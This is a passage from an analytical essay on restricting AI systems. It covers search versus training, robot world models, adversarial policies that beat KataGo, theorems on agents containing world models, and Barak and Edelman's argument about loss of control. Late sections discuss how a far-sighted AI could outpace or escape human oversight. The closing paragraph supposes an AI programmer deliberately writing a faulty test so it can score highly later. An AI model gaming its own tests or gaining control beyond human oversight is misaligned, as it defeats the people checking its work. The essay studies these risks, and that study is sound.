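A policy without search can also fail to finish a game it has already won. The network of Ruoss and colleagues gave nearly the same score, close to 100%, to every move that kept a winning position. It might start one plan for checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. The team's workaround was to let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. So the playing program was not quite free of search after all. (Whether a network does some looking ahead inside its single pass, as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) argues,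 is a separate matter.)

### The exchange rate between training and search

A developer can strengthen a game-playing program with more training or with more search at each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well one replaces the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, in which a network plays against itself using search and learns to imitate the moves the search selects. He then tested networks from different stages of training with searches of between 1 and 512 positions.

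On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training computation played equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. The relationship was a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the search needed for a given strength is proportional to (training computation)^−1.18. A hundred times the training would therefore cut the search needed by a factor of about 225, unless the program reached the point of using no search first.

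Jones had expected search to improve play with much less compute than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play across all of them. But a developer trains a program once, and the program searches at every move. Let T be the compute used for training and S the total compute used for search over the program's lifetime. Training ten times as much adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute if S is more than about 9.6 times T. A program with millions of users could easily pass that point, but one that a laboratory runs a few times would not.

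Replacing a large search completely is harder. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, then measured its strength with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
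| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches add more than all the rest combined. If Jones's exchange rate applied here, matching the last row without search would take roughly 18,000 times as much training, or about 120 years on Braun's machine. That is a long extrapolation from a small board game, and a network this small could not make use of that much training anyway. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of strength with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but that evidence covers only training, not search.

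If the exchange holds even approximately in other fields, forbidding a system to plan when it acts would not put a fixed limit on its ability, because a developer could recover some of the lost ability through more training, though the amount needed would rise steeply.

### Robots that imagine the next few seconds

Robotics is a harder test than chess because nobody can give a robot the exact rules of its world. Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts these with world-action models, which are built on video-generating networks and predict future images as well as actions.

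On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as moving objects around a table, recent robot policies succeed more than 90% of the time, but small changes can make them fail. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that success nearly collapsed when the experimenters moved the objects or slightly altered the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, for instance to the camera angle or the robot's starting position. The models often ignored the instruction altogether, so rewording it made little difference. They had apparently learned which movements usually follow a given scene.

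*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison of policies that do and don't predict the future. It tests two policies built from the same video network and the same action network. One generates a video of the task's next stage, then computes the movements that would produce it. The other skips the video and computes movements from the current image. On standard LIBERO tasks, the policy that generated video scored 97.9% and the other scored 96.9%. On three real-world tasks that were not in their training data, the policy that generated video succeeded in 80% of trials and the other in 13%. In one of these tasks, the policy without video put at least one block into a bowl in 80% of trials, but it never put in all three.

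*Fast-WAM* (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, a policy that skipped the imagined video remained competitive, while leaving video prediction out of training hurt performance much more. The difference may lie in the tests, since Kapoor and colleagues also found almost no gap on familiar tasks. Their proposal, iWAM, takes information about one possible future from a single pass through the video network, without generating the video, and recovers much of the lost generalisation at about a sixth of the delay. An agent may therefore need some information about what comes next, but not a detailed prediction.

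Even the policy that generates video does not plan in the full sense, because it predicts only one future instead of comparing several. Predicting the future also doesn't solve every problem. When the experimenters moved the objects in LIBERO, policies trained in two stages succeeded about 11% of the time with the generated video and 10% without it. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compiled a comparison on LIBERO-Plus in which π0.5, a strong vision-language-action model, succeeded 85.7% of the time overall, against 69.5% for LingBot-VA, which does predict video.

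More varied training seems to help with moved objects. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy trained on scenes with every object in a random position and orientation. The policy's performance fell far more slowly than π0.5's as objects moved further from their usual places. This training works for changes that the engineers thought to randomise.

World models can also help when they are used only during training. In *WorldSample* (2026), adding a learned world model to a real robot's training raised its average success rate on five tasks from 56% to 82%, mainly because the robot learned more from each physical attempt.

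### How to beat a superhuman Go program

An opponent in a game can search for the most harmful input, whereas nobody had designed the changes behind the robot failures to be as harmful as possible. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to do this search against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a network with tree search and plays far better than any human.

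The attacking program trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas an ordinary Go program trains by playing itself. It learned only from its own moves. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the team added a simple rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The team then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This new attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

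| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

The attacker is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat easily. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

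KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a repaired version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs more thoroughly:

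- *More training on ring positions.* New attackers still beat KataGo versions from 2023 and 2024. One won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another discovered an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
- *An arms race.* The team alternately trained KataGo against an attacker and the attacker against KataGo, nine times. The final KataGo could beat almost all the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.
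- *A different type of network.* They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. Ring attacks beat this too.

Since the type of network did not cause the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds the positions it misjudges. The arms race did include such opponents, but each repair mostly covered the particular rings that KataGo had already faced. To a human, the new rings look like minor variations on the old one.

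### What search fixes

These failures occurred even though KataGo had a perfect world model in the rules of Go and used it to examine thousands of positions before each move. Increasing the search lowered the attacker's win rate from 100% to 72%, but the search still depends on the network.

The network first influences which moves the search examines. In Braun's chess program, which uses the standard AlphaZero method, each step of the search follows the move with the highest total of

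Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's estimated value so far, P is the probability the network first gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of searches from the current position. Suppose the move with the highest network probability has P = 0.9 and Q = 0.8, and the only move that avoids disaster is untried, with a provisional Q of 0.6. The search first tries the saving move after about 14 searches if the network gave it a probability of 0.1, but after about 20,000 if the network gave it 0.001.

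The network also scores the positions where the search stops. If a ring is in danger but the search stops before the capture, the score comes from the same network that wrongly evaluates rings. Searching more positions of this kind repeats the error. The search gets reliable information only when it reaches the capture itself or a position the network evaluates correctly.

Search corrects mistakes that become obvious within a few moves, such as a missed checkmate or a pawn capture that allows a strong reply. It helps much less with errors that affect a whole class of positions. A robot that plans would also have to rely on a learned world model, which may be wrong in the same unusual situations as its policy.

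### Which tasks can tolerate rare failures?

The restriction strategy's first premise requires restricted systems to be useful, not perfect. If a policy saves $1 each time someone uses it and fails once in 10,000 uses, it is worth using as long as a failure costs less than $10,000. A warehouse robot that drops a box can usually pick it up again, so it can be worth using even if it fails much more often than that, while a surgical robot that failed that often might not be.

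This calculation assumes that the failure rate in use matches the rate in testing. If an opponent can make the policy fail in 90% of uses, it comes out ahead only if each failure costs less than about $1.11. Ordinary tests would not reveal this weakness, because KataGo almost never lost to anyone who played normally. Fraud detection, trading and security all involve opponents with a reason to search for inputs that cause failures. Weather forecasting has no such opponents, which is one reason learned weather models are a promising use of narrow AI. However, a record-breaking storm is an unusual input, and getting its forecast wrong is expensive.

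Asking a person to take over when the policy is unsure works only if the policy's confidence drops before it fails, and KataGo's dropped too late. Checking the output is safer where an easy and reliable check exists. A program that proposes mathematical proofs can be useful even if most of them are wrong, as long as a proof checker rejects the bad ones, and a chemist can test a predicted protein structure in the laboratory before relying on it. A driverless car's turns can't be checked this way, because no one can tell that a turn was a mistake until the car has made it.

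Using many copies of one policy makes failures worse, because an input that defeats one copy will usually defeat them all. If 1,000 shops use the same fraud detector, a thief who finds a gap in it can rob all of them on the same day.

Narrow systems can still have these problems. KataGo only plays Go, and its attackers could only place a stone or pass. The first premise is therefore well supported for tasks where the inputs are familiar, errors do little harm or can be checked, and there is no opponent. Where someone gains by making the system fail, a developer would need much stronger evidence than a high average score.

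## Whether capable policies end up containing a world model

A chess network that plays without search might still store a way of predicting what comes next. To find out, some researchers examine a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Others try to prove what any sufficiently skilled agent must contain.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's neural network without its search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The team chose puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not, and slightly altered each position so that a different move became best. They then ran the network on the original position while swapping in the altered position's activations, one square at a time.

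For most squares, the swap made little difference. But swapping the activations on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. A probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) could also predict that second move with 92% accuracy. However, the test used positions with one clearly best line of play, so it shows that the network represents a likely future, but not that it compares several.

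Stronger evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone and was never trained to predict anything about the game except future reward. They trained probes to read, from the agent's activations at each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

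Together, the probes' outputs formed a map of the agent's intended route, which the team could watch develop before the agent moved. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and the agent dropped routes that turned out not to work. When the team edited the activations to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. Making the agent wait a few steps at the start gave it more time to compute, which improved both the decoded plan and its success rate. So the agent was using its predictions as well as storing them. However, its network was unusual in having internal loops that let it compute repeatedly before each move, and earlier work had already suggested that agents of this type plan.

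### Patchworks of rules

Other networks perform well with much less structure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. It located the parts of several models that affect the answers, then checked which problems activated each neuron. It found that many neurons each apply a crude rule and the model combines their outputs, and it found no general procedure like the one children learn at school. For 47 + 38, for example, one neuron might favour every answer from 80 to 89 and another every answer that ends in 5, so 85 gets the most support. Disabling the neurons for one kind of rule mainly reduced accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied.

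Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented forces should have needed only a few examples, but this one generalised badly. The formula that best described its predictions was a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves.

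The planet experiment shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence of a deeper world model. It is not a direct test of an agent's world model, because it involved no choice between actions.

These results are consistent if networks learn the structure that their training rewards and little beyond it. In Sokoban, one careless push can make a level unsolvable, so an agent that doesn't look ahead keeps losing. But a network can predict a planet's next position by extending its recent path, without computing a force. The experiments cover only a handful of networks and can't settle whether a sufficiently capable agent could do without a world model.

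### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, a capable policy must contain a world model. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a). The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all the probabilities P_ss′(a) with a known maximum error.

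The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be put in sequence, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

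The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is to do one of these:

- raise its left arm, then try the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- raise its right arm, then try the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The better choice depends on k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better arm |
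|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches arms at k = 3, which suggests that the door opens about three times in ten. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch there too, because at k = 2 the left arm's 38% is well under nine tenths of 62%. A robot with δ = 0.4 could switch at either 2 or 3, so its choices give a less precise estimate. The robot's first action is enough to make the estimate, so nobody needs to watch it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model.

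The error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. (Ten tries at the door make a goal of depth 21, because each try counts as two subgoals and raising the arm adds one.) An agent can be much less reliable and still have to contain an accurate model, if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the error bound falls to 0.07 at depth 901.

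The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An agent might therefore be very capable in the theorem's sense and contain no information about a rare accident.

### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error was 0.17 for the agents with the least experience, tested on goals of depth 10, and 0.03 for those with the most, tested on goals of depth 200 or more. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee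 did not cover any of them.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it is no evidence that model-free learning produces one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with agents that learned only values, much like the delivery robot with its table of routes. Values for a single goal may give little information about where actions lead. In a maze, a square's value depends on its distance from the exit, so two equally distant squares have the same value, and an action's value doesn't show which of them it leads to. Values for several goals can remove the ambiguity, because the two squares will usually be at different distances from some other goal.

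The recovery uses the Bellman equation, in which an action's value is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Letcher and colleagues take the values as given and solve for the probabilities, which is the reverse of ordinary value learning. Suppose an action leads to room A with probability p and otherwise to room B. If, for some goal, the agent values A at 10, B at 4 and the action at 7.6, then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 7.6, so p is 0.6. A third possible room would add a second unknown probability, so an observer would also need the agent's values for a second goal.

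In a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when the results of actions weren't random. The team needed four goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also recovered an accurate model from an agent that controlled Reacher, a simulated arm, and had been trained on only four goals, all about the arm's position. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model on different goals, such as reaching a particular speed of rotation, and these policies were close to optimal in the original simulation.

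An agent trained without a model, on only a handful of goals, thus supplied what was needed to pursue goals of a different kind. This makes it risky to judge a system's potential by the tasks it currently performs. However, the method requires access to the agent's values, policy and reward functions, and all the demonstrations are in small simulations. Extracting a world model from a language model this way would be much harder, if it is possible at all.

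### Agents with short horizons

The theorem is not useful for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a second result for myopic agents, which only have to achieve goals settled by the next state. They show that even if we know an optimal myopic agent's policy, each transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

For each set of target states, an optimal myopic agent picks the action most likely to reach it. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. The agent's behaviour is always compatible with a world where all actions have the same effects, so it doesn't determine any of the transition probabilities.

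Even so, a myopic policy contains some information about how the world works, although it is sometimes taken to contain none. If an agent that wants to reach the garden chooses the back door, the back door must be at least as likely to lead there as any other door. But we can't tell from the choice whether the chances for the back door and another door are 100% and 99%, or 1% and 0%.

The result also depends on which short-term goals the agent can handle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that chooses between betting on some outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% lottery, its choices imply that it puts the probability of the outcome at about 65%. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's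 average failure rate. With ten lotteries and no failures, the typical error is at most 0.05. With one lottery it could be 0.5, which is no better than always guessing 50%.

These bets can be about outcomes a single step ahead, so a myopic agent that is good at them must contain an accurate one-step model. If that model covers every state and action, it can simulate any sequence of actions by using each prediction as the next starting point. Training an agent on a short horizon therefore doesn't stop someone from using its model to plan further ahead, although errors may build up along the way.

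### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to imply that even simple controllers must contain models. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, and people still cite the title as though it settled the matter.

Richens and colleagues explain that the good regulator theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model, but it can assign the same action to every state. A spring that always pushes a door shut keeps the door's position very predictable, but nobody could use the spring to predict what the door would do if someone pushed it the other way.

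The newer theorem makes much stronger assumptions about the agent and reaches a much stronger conclusion. A policy can't succeed at a wide range of goals if it ignores its goal or fails to distinguish likely results from unlikely ones. Similarly, Nayebi's version assumes that the tests include some clearly likely outcomes and some clearly unlikely ones, so an agent can't do well by always giving the same answer.

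### How much a single-purpose agent must know

Many narrow systems have a single distant goal, so neither of Richens's theorems fits them well. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They assume that the policy is optimal for one reward function and that an observer initially considers every possible environment equally likely. In a world with n states and m actions, learning the policy then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

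If two actions swap their effects in some state, the optimal policy swaps its choice there too. By this symmetry, each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal means identifying one of mⁿ equally likely possibilities.

For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in Richens's experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of that world has 1,900 independent probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 19), so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. The amount is the same whether the agent maximises its reward over a few steps or indefinitely, and by this measure the number of goals an agent has matters more than how distant they are.

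This supports the idea that a narrow agent can be very good at its job without a full world model. But the calculation measures only what the policy reveals, and a network's parameters may contain more. Even a little information per state also adds up in a large world. Chess has too many positions to list a move for each in a table, so a chess network has to compress its choices, and looking ahead internally may be one of the more efficient ways to do that. This would explain why the Leela and Sokoban networks look ahead even though each plays only one game.

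### Testing the assumptions

Several papers from 2026 relax the conditions of Richens's main theorem, which assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is looser for agents that randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the maximum error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't.

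Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not be as general. The door example required goals that allow any order of openings and failures, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly. He needs only goals with two options, such as three openings in a row or seven failures in a row.

The problem is harder when an agent can observe only part of the world, as when a robot can't see behind a closed door or a poker player can't see the other players' cards. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds, but the goals in his proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent might achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the conclusion can fail. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, an agent can behave optimally without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

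Nayebi uses bets about observations to show that the agent needs a certain kind of memory. For example, two corridors might look identical, but a bet that the next door is unlocked wins 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. An agent that forgets which corridor it entered will lose, averaged over the two, 37.5% of the success it could have had. To do better, it must remember something that separates them. The results also require good performance only on average, which is more realistic than requiring it on every goal.

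Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, raise a more basic objection. They prove that for a suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state and goal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that succeeds 1% less often than the best agent at each subgoal would succeed about 36% as often at depth 101 and less than 1% as often at depth 501. Putting these figures into Richens's formula with P = 0.5 gives a maximum error of about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.39 at depth 501. For this agent, the maximum error never gets much below 0.12, and longer goals eventually increase it.

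Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents know only parts of the world, and they offer a way to check an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when sent for the pen and paper. The check requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can't reveal what an agent knows about a system that nobody else has modelled.

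Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that an agent which can carry out a set of instructions given in words must contain a partial world model that covers the situations in which those instructions can succeed. For example, a robot that can pick up any uncovered block when told to must be able to predict what happens when it closes its gripper next to one, but it needn't be able to predict what happens when it does so on the far side of the room.

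The proof assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, or to a game of chess, where captured pieces don't return. It also doesn't cover most disasters, which are hard to reverse. The proof requires the agent to repeat an action many times, so it can't show that a capable agent must understand actions that nobody can take twice. Nayebi's bets avoid this problem because each involves a single run of actions from the current situation, but they assume that someone has tested the agent on bets about those actions.

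Finally, a policy can contain a world model without using it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an action would involve no prediction. Nobody could build such a table for an interesting environment, because the number of goals grows too fast with depth. A real network has to compute its answers, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does so by planning, like the Sokoban agent, or through a large collection of rules, like the language models doing arithmetic.

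### Consequences for the restriction strategy

If the theorem roughly holds for real systems, developers can't make a general, far-sighted agent safe by keeping it ignorant of how the world works, because it would need that knowledge to do its job. To limit what a system knows, they have to limit the range or depth of the goals it can achieve, which is what the restriction strategy proposes.

The theorems give weaker support to the claim that restricted systems will lack foresight. They show that a myopic agent need not have a full world model, and that a single-purpose agent can be optimal with very little information about its environment. Neither result shows that a trained agent will learn only the minimum it needs. Sokoban is a very narrow task, yet the agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan. A developer who trains a system on immediate rewards, or on one task, would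 still have to check what it had learned.

The recovery methods could help with such checks, which would support the strategy's third premise, that developers can build the restriction in and verify it. If someone can extract a good model of human behaviour from a program that is only supposed to schedule deliveries, the program is less narrow than its label suggests. A failed extraction is much less informative. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good world model may still perform badly, for example because it plans poorly. Their method could then miss the model. It also works only on a system that accepts different goals, so it can't be applied directly to a program with one fixed purpose.

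Finding a world model would not by itself show that a system is dangerous, since a route planner has one too. Some safety proposals depend on an accurate world model, which engineers would use to check an agent's plans before the agent carries them out.

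## Whether better reasoning still pays over long horizons

A world model lets a system plan, but errors in its predictions usually grow as it looks further ahead. Beyond some point, even a very good planner may do no better than a simple rule. If that point comes early, systems restricted to short horizons lose little, which would support the restriction strategy's first premise.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay, apply this idea to *loss of control*, a scenario in which AI systems pursue their own goals and become too powerful for people to stop. They assume that AI will eventually far outperform today's humans in many fields. Loss of control then depends on two hypotheses:

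1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman accept the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. A hostile AI with long-term goals would face future humans aided by the best short-term AI systems. If those systems are good enough at science, engineering and computer security, the humans would not be badly outmatched.

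The essay uses "short-term" broadly enough to include winning a chess game, designing a bridge, driving a car and writing a program to a specification. A long-term goal is something like maximising a company's value over a decade. Most coding agents would therefore count as short-term, and the essay argues for leaving years-long strategy to people, rather than for AI that never acts.

Loss of control also probably does not depend on the second hypothesis being true. An AI strategist could use short-term AI systems too, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge. If both sides have similar tools and plan equally well, the outcome may depend on who controls more money and computers. Owners might give an AI control of these because it is cheaper than a human manager, even if it is no better.

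### How far ahead prediction helps

Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis mainly because forecasts get less accurate over longer horizons, until they are no better than a simple baseline. Detailed weather simulations are very useful for the next few days, but for a date next year the historical average does as well. They think companies and countries are similarly unpredictable because so many people interact in them.

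A simple calculation shows how severe this limit can be. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements then extends the useful forecast by two days, and making the measurements 1,000 times as accurate extends it by about 20. In general,

useful range = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

If a company's affairs behave like this, a huge advantage in analysis lets the planner see only slightly further ahead.

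A commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs only one long plan to gain a significant advantage, so it isn't enough to show that such plans usually fail. This seems right, because some distant outcomes are predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Stockholm on a particular day ten years from now, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. A good strategist would look for plans that depend on the predictable parts of the future. People can find many of these plans too, so the AI's advantage would come from the ones they overlook, and nobody knows how many there are.

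A strategist can also revise a plan along the way. The fielder who follows the gaze rule reaches the ball without knowing where it will land, and a ship can reach a distant port without a forecast of the currents. Suppose currents push the ship about 1 km to the left or right of its course each hour, at random. After 100 hours without corrections, the ship will typically be about 10 km off course, because random errors grow with the square root of time. If the crew corrects the course every hour, the ship will be only about 1 km off.

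So bad long-range forecasts don't always lead to bad long-range results. But a human leader using short-term AI tools, roughly the arrangement Barak and Edelman recommend, can also correct course often. The main advantage of an AI acting alone would be speed. If the ship had to wait a day for a person to approve each correction, it would drift about 5 km. A day's delay may be harmless in a construction project, but it could decide the outcome of a cyberattack.

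### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains how each would improve a metric that people understand. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human makes the decision and can later check whether market share rose.

Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose long-term strategy has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who can examine an enormous tree of moves and replies. The strategy succeeds only if the company follows it to the end, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little to no evidence that such elaborate strategies work in the real world, and they doubt that sensible boards would accept them.

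They add that people could get much of a far-sighted system's ability without putting it in charge. Engineers might extract useful short-term components from it, and it could explain its reasoning to people who could not have found the answer themselves, much as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics. This works best when people can check the explanation. A proof is easy to check once found, but a claim about how a market will look in ten years may not be.

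The comparison leaves out an intermediate case, an AI that sets strategy, reports its results every quarter and changes course when necessary. A board could judge it by its record, as boards judge human executives, without following every decision. A footnote in the essay suggests that the adviser arrangement may not last. Teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. But chess is much more predictable than business, so human judgment might stay useful for longer in business.

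### Test scores and pay

To support the claim that long-term decisions depend less on intelligence, Barak and Edelman cite test results from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. These are some of the averages for men in different occupations:

| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
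| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Executives and politicians earn more than doctors and economists but have lower cognitive scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

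This is weak evidence about superhuman AI. All the scores come from the human range, and a system that can read every document in a company overnight is far outside it. High scorers may prefer medicine, and boards may choose executives for their confidence or connections. Pay may reflect bargaining power as well as results. Chief executives who run larger firms have higher scores than those who run smaller ones, which fits the view that better reasoning helps over long horizons at least as well as the view that it doesn't. If strategic decisions are worth as much as executives' pay suggests, even a small improvement in them would be valuable.

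### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman's next argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Suppose the reward comes only after 100 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. Only about one attempt in 38,000 will reach the reward, so the system has very little to learn from. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move, but a company can't go back to last year and try a different decision.

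They therefore expect powerful AI to come mostly from training on short objectives, such as predicting the next word. They also doubt that such a system would change much through experience on the job. Training might cover a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million a year. At that rate, reading a trillion tokens would take half a million years, although the essay gives 5 million.

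Distant rewards are less of a problem for a system that is already competent. If the chance of a dead end falls from 10% to 1% per step, 37% of attempts reach a reward about 100 steps away. Word prediction can provide this initial competence, and reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But software can check answers in these fields. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

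Finally, Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on a short objective will consistently develop a long-term goal only if the goal is related to that objective. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests for a task. After training, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could fail one task on purpose by writing a faulty test, then use that test to score highly on later tasks. They expect it won't do this, because its training rewarded each task separately.

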